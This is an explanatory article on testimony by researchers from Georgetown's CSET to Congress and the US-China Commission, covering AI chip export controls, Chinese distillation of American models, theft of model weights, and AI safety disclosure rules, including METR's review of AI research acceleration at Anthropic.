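# CSET's testimony to the US Congress on AI, chips and China

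## Who testifies for CSET and how a hearing works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Its researchers study artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, cybersecurity and biotechnology, focusing mainly on national security and China. Since 2019 they have testified to committees of the US Congress and to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission ("the Commission"), a body that Congress created to advise it on China.

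Much of the testimony concerns export controls, which ban or require a licence for the sale of listed goods to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to restrict sales to China of the best of these chips and the machines used to make them. Legislators have asked ever since whether the restrictions work. Later hearings covered the theft of American AI models and the safety of AI models.

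### Directors and donors

CSET opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny. Good Ventures' grant page, *Georgetown University*, describes him as a former director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research organisation of the US intelligence services. Dewey Murdick later led the centre for nearly five years, according to its newsletter (CSET, 2025). Helen Toner, a co-founder, succeeded him on an interim basis on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still had the interim title in April 2026, but by August 2026 her CSET staff page, *Helen Toner*, listed her as Executive Director.

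Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that lists the risks of advanced AI among its concerns and once employed Toner as an analyst. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* records the founding grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. The organisation gave more in January 2021, and another $38.92 million over three years that August. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, gives a higher figure for what is apparently the same grant, but Open Philanthropy's own number is safer to use. The Hoya reported that the centre had by then raised over $100 million, enough to last through 2025.

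Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant page lists $3 million over three years from March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation added $275,000 in October 2024. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among the 2025 donors. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more that year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Nvidia, a chip designer subject to the export controls on sales to China, gave less than $15,000.

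### One appearance, from invitation to printed record

Hanna Dohmen, a CSET research analyst who works on chip export controls, testified to the Commission on 6 February 2025. The hearing was about Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing issued ten years earlier. Ten witnesses sat on three panels, and Dohmen's panel covered the next decade of technology competition.

Witnesses testify by invitation and are given questions to answer. According to the printed record of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), Vice Chair Randall Schriver thought perhaps the most important question set for this panel was whether the United States needed new measures to boost its own capabilities and stop technology leaking to China, or could rely on outpacing it.

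The witness replies first on paper. Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, filed twelve pages with 44 footnotes. She described how Chinese state research feeds industry, assessed the chip controls, and closed with requests to policymakers:

- Set up a research centre that tracks foreign science and technology from openly available sources.
- Require the Department of Commerce to test new export controls against possible scenarios before it imposes them, and give more money to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls.
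- Put American innovation first, through basic research, training and domestic manufacturing.

Commissioners read these papers in advance; Schriver said he had reviewed them all. The spoken statement that follows lasts a few minutes, and Dohmen's fills less than two printed pages. She repeated her requests aloud but left out details, including that Commerce should consider how China might respond to each new control and that BIS should check regularly afterwards whether the controls were meeting their aims. Those checks, part of her second request, would let Congress find out whether a control had failed.

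The commissioners then ask questions in timed turns, and these can go well beyond the written testimony. Commissioner Michael Kuiken asked another witness about a government drive towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Dohmen, who does not discuss AGI in her paper, added that China was trying several routes to it, not only large language models. When Kuiken asked her to explain, she mentioned brain-computer interfaces, deferred to technical experts on the rest, and offered to send a report by her colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang. When the Commission's chair, Reva Price, asked what she would do with a magic wand, Dohmen's answer included better immigration policy for skilled workers, which she had left out of her written requests.

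After a hearing, legislators often send witnesses further written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers. The contents list for Dohmen's hearing includes no questions for the record. The 217-page hearing record contains both the transcript and the prepared statements, so a quotation from "Dohmen's testimony" may come from her footnoted statement or from an answer she gave on the spot. The prepared statement is usually the better guide to what a witness thinks.

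### How the Commission differs from a committee

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, through that year's defence authorisation law, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization. Kuiken said at Dohmen's hearing that Congress did so because it trusted neither China nor the executive branch over the new trade terms. The leaders of the two parties in Congress choose the commissioners, who are not sitting legislators.

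The Commission holds hearings and sends Congress a report with recommendations, due by statute each December, but it cannot pass or amend laws. Its leading recommendation in 2024 was a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Only Congress could create and fund such a programme. An idea that a CSET witness brings to the Commission therefore has to get into the annual report and then through Congress.

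Members of a congressional committee can draft, amend and vote on bills, and they can use a hearing to put pressure on a company or a department. In the Axios interview *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, Toner called asking questions "an important power Congress has" and suggested that legislators question AI company executives.

House committees, unlike the Commission, require nongovernmental witnesses to file a "Truth in Testimony" form with their written statement. Witnesses must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, related to the subject of the hearing. They must also state whether they hold a position of trust, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in the subject. The form does not cover gifts from private foundations and companies. Since CSET's large grants came from private donors, the form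 reveals little about who funds its research, and the donor list in its annual report is more useful.

### The main appearances

The witnesses are mostly CSET's own researchers, and some have worked in government. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity, worked on the National Security Council staff while on loan from CSET. William Hannas is CSET's lead analyst and specialises in how China acquires foreign technology.

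CSET's notices outline what most of the witnesses said at their hearings. CSET covers the three witnesses of 2019, CSET (2026) covers Toner's Senate appearance, and CSET (2026) covers Lohn's. For Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, the table gives the point Dohmen later cited them for.

| Date | Witness | Body | Main request or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Helen Toner | The Commission | Reform immigration and take part in setting technical standards |
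| June 2019 | Jeff Ding | The Commission | The US leads in foundational AI; China does well at business applications |
| June 2019 | Elsa Kania | The Commission | China's military treats AI as a strategic technology and works closely with universities |
| August 2022 | Emily Weinstein | The Commission | Export controls delay China and raise its costs |
| May 2024 | Kevin Wolf | The Commission | Show allies more clearly how chips and chipmaking equipment connect to the risks of AI |
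| February 2025 | Hanna Dohmen | The Commission | Monitor Chinese technology, test controls in advance, invest at home |
| May 2025 | Helen Toner | House Judiciary subcommittee | Improve security and transparency around the most capable US models |
| July 2025 | William Hannas | Senate Small Business Committee | Protect small firms from Chinese technology transfer and espionage |
| April 2026 | Helen Toner | Senate Judiciary Committee | Share threat intelligence and help companies to spot misuse of their models |
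| April 2026 | Andrew Lohn | The Commission | Make public support for AI developers conditional on protection against theft |

The list is incomplete. Matheny testified to the House Budget Committee in September 2020, and Weinstein and Zachary Arnold testified to the Commission in March 2021. Lohn testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in May 2022, Murdick to the House Science Committee in 2023, and Toner to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. Anna Puglisi and Will Hunt also testified while at CSET. The centre's own summaries are also incomplete. The highlights in its annual report for 2025 include Toner's and Hannas's hearings but omit Dohmen's. Toner's staff page, which runs to August 2026, lists no testimony by her after April.

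### What the witnesses draw on

CSET's staff list, *Our Team*, includes a translation manager and several data scientists and software engineers, which is unusual for a think tank and explains much about its testimony. The centre translates Chinese plans and budgets into English, counts scientific papers, and maps which countries supply each stage of chip production. For a study published in September 2025, its researchers went through nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military.

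Dohmen's account of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is typical. The academy is a state research organisation under the State Council, China's cabinet. Dohmen reported that it oversees 115 institutes, employs over 60,000 researchers and has an annual budget of about $23.5 billion. She cited CSET's translation of the academy's own budget document and an earlier CSET report. Another translated document, the academy's plan for 2016 to 2020, set a target of more than 5,000 new companies, but her testimony gives no figure for how many were created.

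Dohmen called a paper highly cited if it ranked in the top tenth of its field for citations in a given year. By that standard, the academy's output of highly cited papers in science and engineering more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, and its institutes now lead every other research institution in the world. The number of its highly cited researchers rose from fewer than 40 in 2014 to over 200 in 2022. She warned that such counts are "an imperfect proxy for impact". They show which work other scientists noticed, but are weak evidence of whether a factory or an army can use it.

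For that link, she used investment records. CAS Star, one of the academy's venture capital arms, had invested in more than 470 technology companies by April 2024, including Zhipu AI, one of China's leading AI start-ups. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This evidence is firmer because it connects a specific state investor to a specific company that the US has penalised.

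Most of this material was already public. Dohmen's footnotes repeatedly cite *Fueling China's Innovation*, an October 2024 CSET report she wrote with Weinstein and two other colleagues. The hearing brought the material to an audience that could ask questions about it.

### Whose views they are

Dohmen states in her first footnote that the opinions are hers alone and do not represent CSET or the Atlantic Council, another think tank where she held a fellowship. She repeated this aloud within her first minute of speaking. In practice, CSET has no single official position on export controls or AI safety, so two of its witnesses may disagree.

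In practice, the separation between the witnesses and CSET is looser. CSET publicises its researchers' hearings as achievements of the centre, and its annual report credits the "team" with Toner's May 2025 testimony. Researchers also repeat one another's proposals. When Dohmen proposed a monitoring centre, she said that CSET researchers had recommended one before. And when the executive director testifies, few listeners will separate her opinions from CSET's. It is still more accurate to attribute an argument to Dohmen or Toner than to CSET, especially on chip controls, where the witnesses' emphasis shifted as the evidence came in.

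## What the witnesses said chip export controls can and cannot do

Controls on AI chips restrict sales of the chips themselves, while controls on chipmaking equipment withhold the machines China would need to make substitutes. BIS requires a licence to sell a Chinese buyer any chip above a set performance limit, but weaker chips remain legal to sell. Few companies can build the lithography machines that a factory needs to print advanced circuits. Zachary Arnold, a CSET research fellow, put the price of a high-end one at about $170 million in 2021. Emily Weinstein cited the head of a Chinese manufacturer who said that his firm could not copy the machines of ASML, the Dutch market leader, even with the blueprints.

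Both controls apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule covers every semiconductor in the world, according to Kevin Wolf's statement in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024).

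BIS built the system in yearly steps:

- **October 2022:** controls on AI chips, supercomputers, advanced chip production and chipmaking equipment, with limits on the help Americans may give to such production in China.
- **October 2023:** many more types of chip, licences for shipments to countries that might pass chips on, and licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with Chinese headquarters.
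- **December 2024:** new restrictions on certain chipmaking equipment produced abroad.

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". CSET's witnesses made more modest claims about what chip export controls could achieve.

### Warnings from before the rules

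Arnold testified in March 2021 at a hearing on investment in China. He thought the United States and its allies had their greatest, and probably most durable, advantages in fields where accumulated know-how matters most and newcomers struggle to enter. His examples included high-end chips and chipmaking equipment, which BIS restricted nineteen months later.

But Arnold doubted that such leads would bring lasting power. Chinese companies had become leaders in facial recognition with techniques that had spread only a few years earlier, so a change of method can erase a lead. American chip firms also relied on Chinese revenue to pay for their research. A military gains nothing from commercial technology it cannot adapt and deploy. He argued that the United States might have no significant military advantage even if China trailed in every field.

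Weinstein testified in August 2022, two months before the first big rule, about the joint controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Those controls looked very effective at the time. The value of US exports in the newly controlled categories had fallen by 95.9 percent from the same months of 2021. She also cited a Russian government document suggesting that Russia's economy could shrink by 12.4 percent that year. It shrank far less, which is a reason to be cautious about early assessments of any export control.

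Weinstein did not expect the Russian result to carry over to China. China makes far more of its own technology and is central to many supply chains, and she thought allies were unlikely to join a similar effort unless China invaded Taiwan. She said controls could impose "strategic delay" on China but could not cripple its high-tech industries or stop it innovating.

She also warned that controls imposed by one country can backfire. In 1999 the US government, acting without its allies, moved satellites onto its munitions list. The American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and China became a leading space power anyway. Other causes may explain part of the fall, since the 1995 figure predates the policy change by four years. BIS estimated the losses from export controls directly, and found that they cost the industry between $988 million and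 $2 billion in foreign sales from 2009 to 2012.

She proposed a new export control group of technologically advanced democracies, including Taiwan. The four existing groups deal mainly with weapons and decide by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of them.

### Why allies were not persuaded

Wolf, who had written with Weinstein about such a group, testified in May 2024 about how the China controls had been received abroad. He is a former BIS official and a partner at the law firm Akin, and he told the Commission that he advises many US companies. The hearing record lists Akin as his affiliation, though Dohmen credits his testimony to CSET.

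Most people Wolf met at conferences abroad accepted controls only on goods directly linked to a weapon. One comment he heard was, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Many suspected that Washington wanted to help American firms. Wolf answered that engineers need a supercomputer to design a modern missile, the supercomputer needs advanced chips, the chips need special machines, and the machines need parts and servicing, so controls at each stage slow efforts to modernise the weapon. He said that most listeners then understood the motive better, but few outside a small circle of officials in close allied countries accepted the need for the policy.

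This mattered because Wolf judged each control largely by how many countries shared it. Japan and the Netherlands had restricted some chipmaking equipment in 2023, and he expected these joint controls to be "quite effective" at delaying advanced chip production in China, though they had only just begun to work because of grace periods. He was more pessimistic about the American controls on particular Chinese companies, on end uses and on services, because no other country had adopted any of them. An American engineer might have to stop servicing a Chinese factory's machines while a Dutch or Japanese engineer carried on. Over time, foreign manufacturers could also design American parts out of their products. Wolf acknowledged that he was relying on anecdotes and impressions, but the gap between American and allied law was documented.

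### Dohmen's two aims

In February 2025, Dohmen drew on both Weinstein and Wolf, but she distinguished more clearly than their testimony had between the Biden administration's two aims, slowing China's military modernisation and slowing its development of AI. She judged the controls separately against each.

She thought they would do little to slow the military, for these reasons:

1. Most current weapons use mature, well-tested chips, which the controls leave alone.
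2. Some military AI needs relatively little computing power. Computer vision models, which can pick out threats in images, need less than large language models.
3. For the rest, the army can combine weaker chips bought legally, chips made in China and smuggled chips.

The controls might make military modernisation more expensive, but Beijing has a record of spending what its strategic goals require. This is a problem for Wolf's case to the allies, which rests on the military aim, because Dohmen thought the controls were least likely to achieve that aim. Both could be right if advanced chips matter more to future weapons than to present ones, and Dohmen accepted that they might. But an ally asked to give up sales to China could reasonably want evidence that they do.

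She thought it was too soon to judge the controls' effect on AI. Some of the most advanced Chinese models still ran on American chips, which were either permitted under the rules, smuggled, or stockpiled before the rules took effect. She expected the stockpiles to last a few years. After that, demand would probably outgrow what Chinese factories could make, if better models continued to need more compute.

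An example with invented numbers shows why the effect comes late. Suppose China's AI companies hold 300,000 foreign chips when the controls begin, and Chinese factories add 50,000 comparable ones each year. The companies need 100,000 chips in the first year, and that number doubles every year. Assume no chips wear out.

| Year of controls | Chips needed | Chips available | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
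| 1 | 100,000 | 350,000 | None |
| 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 | None |
| 3 | 400,000 | 450,000 | None |
| 4 | 800,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

In the third year the companies have no shortage, and the policy might look like a failure. A year later they lack more than a third of the chips they need. That shortage is easy to undo. It would disappear if the United States licensed 300,000 chips in the fourth year, if smugglers delivered as many, or if engineers found a way to do the same work with half the chips. Dohmen took the last possibility seriously because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an advanced model on limited hardware.

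She considered the equipment controls probably more effective than the chip controls, partly because Japan and the Netherlands had joined them. Chinese factories could make chips at the 7-nanometre level, which is behind the leading edge, but their share of usable chips was far below the industry norm, and they still depended heavily on foreign machines. They had also stockpiled machines, so the equipment controls, too, would take time to have an effect.

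Her main warning was that controls can cause a shortage now but strengthen Chinese suppliers over time. Before the controls, Beijing's push for self-sufficiency conflicted with commercial interests, because Chinese factories preferred foreign machines and Chinese customers preferred Nvidia's chips. The controls pushed these buyers towards domestic suppliers, which can spend the extra revenue on research. She wanted Washington to put American innovation first because it has more influence over that than over China's progress.

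### Toner's "huge success"

Three months later Helen Toner sounded much more confident. She told a House Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May 2025 that the controls were "a huge success", then softened this to say that they at least showed signs of success, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*. She acknowledged that the government had applied and enforced the controls imperfectly, but said they would work if it kept them in place.

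Toner and Dohmen differed partly because they were discussing different goals. Toner was speaking about the American lead in AI, for which she called access to advanced chips the country's biggest advantage. Her reported remarks do not cover whether the Chinese army can get the chips it needs, a point on which Dohmen was pessimistic. Both women wanted strong equipment controls, which Toner described as a "huge piece that often gets neglected".

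Dohmen and Toner did disagree about AI itself, and they drew different conclusions from DeepSeek. Dohmen took its engineering as a sign that Chinese companies might work around a shortage of chips. Toner stressed that DeepSeek had bought its chips during a gap in the rules in 2023, before BIS tightened them, and could no longer buy that kind. She added that its chief executive had named access to advanced chips as his biggest limitation.

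That is good evidence that the controls had caused difficulties, but weaker evidence of a growing American lead, since a company can be short of chips and still catch up. Toner's hedged claim that there were "signs" of success fits what anyone could know in May 2025 better than the phrase people remember. Dohmen made the safer assessment in writing, that it was "too soon to judge".

Another witness at the hearing, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the controls "utterly" futile. Export Compliance Daily reported that he blamed loopholes, third countries and subsidies, and said American firms were burdened by regulation and losing markets. His complaints include reasons both to tighten the controls (loopholes) and to relax them (lost markets).

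### Sell more, or close the gaps

Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive until November 2026, argued that the controls had failed because they handed Chinese customers to domestic rivals such as Huawei. He thought it better for Chinese developers to keep building with American chips and software, and for the revenue to fund American research. Several points in the CSET testimony support him. Arnold noted how much American chip research depends on Chinese sales, Weinstein described how the satellite industry lost its foreign customers, and Dohmen described the protected market that the controls create.

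The effect of selling Nvidia chips in China depends on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to the total. If Chinese factories have spare capacity, American sales take business from them. If they already sell everything they can make, each American chip gives China's AI companies extra compute and does little to hold back Huawei. Dohmen's forecast that demand would outrun domestic production implies that Chinese factories would sell all they make, at least while the equipment controls hold. She and Weinstein also pointed out that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency began well before the controls, so renewed sales might not end it.

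Advocates of tighter rules say that the controls have never been fairly tested. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Attorney General on 17 November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Their letter, organised by the AI advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had continued to supply customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China. The letter proves nothing about Nvidia's conduct, and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

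### What has happened since

In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip a generation behind the company's best. It began to consider licence applications case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them. The change did not guarantee sales, since exporters still needed licences and buyers still had to place orders. But it came within the "next few years" in which Dohmen had expected the stockpiles to run down, and a large volume of H200 sales would postpone the shortage she predicted.

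The best-known smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says investigators suspect the company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The Department of Justice (2026) now runs the criminal investigation, which is still open, so the case does not yet provide a reliable count of smuggled chips. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.

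Megaspeed's rental business exposed a separate gap in the controls, which dealt mainly with physical shipments. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a new rule to treat remote use like physical shipments.

The rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count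 as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect on them will not be visible before 2027.

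Politics also affected the timing of enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. Dohmen's forecast assumed the controls would stay in place, and Toner explicitly stated this as a condition.

Chinese models remain close behind the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones available to the public. For each open model, he counted the days since a closed model had first matched its score on a common index. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on its release in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026,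 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date, although Amazon can buy chips freely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months.

These figures suggest that the controls did not quickly open a wide gap between American and Chinese models. They are consistent with "strategic delay", but a lag of two or three months is modest, and other causes may account for part of it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger. His index also does not measure how many customers a model's maker has the chips to serve, only how good the model is. Dohmen's forecast covered the use of AI as well as its development, and a chip shortage might affect use first.

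The effect of the controls is hard to measure because there is no version of these years without them to compare against, and because the controls kept changing. Chinese companies drew on stockpiles, smuggled chips, rented chips and, from January 2026, a legal route to the H200. They also used distillation, training models on a stronger model's outputs. Model rankings can't be used to settle the dispute over the controls, because when a Chinese model does well, supporters can point to the leaks and opponents can say that the leaks were always part of the policy. Counts of the chips Chinese companies run, and the prices they pay for them, would be better evidence. For the equipment controls, which the H200 rule left alone and in which Dohmen had more confidence, the most useful figure would be the number of usable advanced chips Chinese factories make each year.

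## AI safety, stolen models and skilled workers

CSET's witnesses have testified about AI models as well as the chips used to train them. They want companies to be more open about the dangers of their models and to guard the models better against theft. These requests can conflict, because a company may refuse to disclose something on the ground that a rival could use it.

### The gap between insiders and the public

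From 2021 until November 2023, Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI. Ten months after leaving, Toner (2024) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI insiders and the public differed most over AGI. She said policymakers tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing, while it was a serious goal at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies. Many staff there thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

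Many of the same people thought that success could be disastrous. Toner quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Such quotations are good evidence of what insiders believe, but not good evidence that those beliefs are right. Toner told the senators that she did not know how soon smarter-than-human AI would arrive or how hard it would be to control.

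Her case for acting did not need a date. Nobody had an agreed method for measuring how capable or dangerous a model was, she wrote, and the existing safety techniques were "bandaids". Competition meanwhile pushed companies to release models quickly, so that in some of them the launch date determined how much safety work got done. Companies replied that the science was too young for regulation. Toner answered that they kept building more powerful systems on the same young science. She made six requests:

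- Require developers of high-stakes AI systems to disclose more about them.
- Fund research into measuring AI and making it safe.
- Support independent audits, for example through a federal authority that licenses auditors.
- Protect employees who report safety concerns.
- Bring more technical experts into government.
- Clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Toner's spoken testimony that these steps would "in no way impede further innovation". In her written testimony, she wrote more cautiously that targeted regulation "does not have to" slow innovation. The written version is easier to defend because audits and disclosure rules cost something, and she did not estimate how much.

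She also rejected the common argument that regulation would give the lead to China, which she thought was far from overtaking the United States. Two years later, American models still lead, but the best Chinese open model is only two or three months behind. A rule that did cause delay would therefore matter more now than in 2024.

### What companies should disclose

In April 2026 Toner (2026) gave the full Judiciary Committee a more specific list. She adapted this testimony from the statement on trade secrets that she had filed for her House hearing in May 2025. She wanted companies to share five kinds of information:

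- **Test results:** what a model can do and what risks it poses. Companies currently decide for themselves what to reveal and when.
- **Goals:** what developers train a model to aim for, including how it should weigh free speech against avoiding hate speech. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a version of this.
- **Safety cases:** a developer's reasons for thinking that its precautions are sufficient.
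- **Internal use:** how far a company relies on AI to do its own AI research. Many researchers fear a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.
- **Whistleblower reports:** warnings from employees about risks to the public. Existing law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and a dangerous decision may be legal.

Toner argued that this list barely overlaps with trade secrets. The valuable secrets concern how a company builds a model: its design, training method, full datasets and finished weights. Her list mostly concerns what the model does and whether there are good grounds to call it safe. Learning that a model gives dangerous help with bioweapons would not show a rival how to build it.

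Instead of publishing sensitive items, she suggested, a company could report them only to the government, or let an independent auditor work inside its offices under a non-disclosure agreement. She added that spies can already attack the computers where companies keep their secrets, so the risk of sharing those secrets should be compared with that existing risk.

The overlap is small partly because she changed her disclosure request. It included training data in 2024, but in 2026 she left that out and counted full datasets as commercially sensitive.

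### A hard case: Anthropic and METR

Internal use of AI is the most difficult item on the list. Anthropic has since put it to a practical test by letting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's wide uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

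Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the company cut the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. A legislator would need that analysis to judge whether a feedback loop is close, but a rival would want it to learn which obstacles matter. Toner's claim therefore holds for METR's headline estimate but not for much of the evidence behind it.

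The case better supports her proposal for auditors. METR saw the confidential material and could tell readers where the redactions affected its findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the affair, that Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in the public version of its August report, but conceded in the private version that it could plausibly be higher. The public would not have known about this difference without an outside reader of the private version.

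Confidential disclosure to public authorities has gone less well. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

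Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily and kept the right to redact. Toner wanted American law to require disclosure, which would take part of that choice away from the company. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress could subpoena the full report.

Toner put the danger more bluntly when she answered Senator Josh Hawley at the April hearing. As things stood, she said, the winner of any AI race between the United States and China "is the AI". CSET also quoted her as saying she wanted the American industry to stay ahead, but the country would gain nothing if AI ended up "overrunning the entire planet". The reply is firmer than her 2024 testimony, in which she said she did not know how hard advanced AI would be to control. It explains why she asked for safety disclosures at a hearing about Chinese theft, because the United States gains little from a lead over China if the leading company cannot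 control its AI.

### Why distillation cannot copy a whole model

The April hearing followed reports that Chinese companies were distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to improve an existing Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

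Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google uses it to turn its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil another company's model to build a competing product, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service.

A customer who distils a model trains another model on its answers, without receiving its weights. The customer must already have that other model, and the chips and engineers to train it. Several thousand good answers about mathematics may make it better at mathematics, but they leave out most of what the stronger model can do. Toner concluded that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of development, chiefly by supplying training data, but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

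She placed it among four targets for theft:

| Target | What the thief gets | Case Toner cited |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The weights, a file of probably several terabytes that gives the thief all the model's abilities | None |
| Algorithms | Methods for designing and training models, sometimes short enough to fit in a sentence | An intruder took information from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 |
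| Data | The text, examples and ratings used in training | Hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a data supplier, in 2026 |
| Hardware | Chip designs, which are of limited use without a leading-edge factory | Linwei Ding took confidential files from Google, many about its AI chips |

In January 2026, Ding, a Chinese national, became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Toner did not say who was behind the OpenAI and Mercor breaches, so her cases are better evidence that AI companies are vulnerable than that there is a Chinese campaign. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who testified beside her in 2024, gave the strongest evidence of that vulnerability. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including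 GPT-4.

### How much distillation explains

Toner took her main figures on distillation from Anthropic. The company reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. By this count the effort was large, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it, and its figures don't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

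Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so closely, and she credited their scientists with real innovation. She warned Congress against rules aimed only at distillation. Stricter screening would block some honest customers, and assigning staff to catch distillers could take them away from looking for Chinese hackers who use American models in cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies detect all kinds of misuse.

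Five months later, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took a stronger view. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu, the start-up in Dohmen's testimony) of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' AI development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

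An American official told Reuters anonymously that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers, also speaking anonymously, disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which show that distillation has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing encourages it without telling companies to distil American models.

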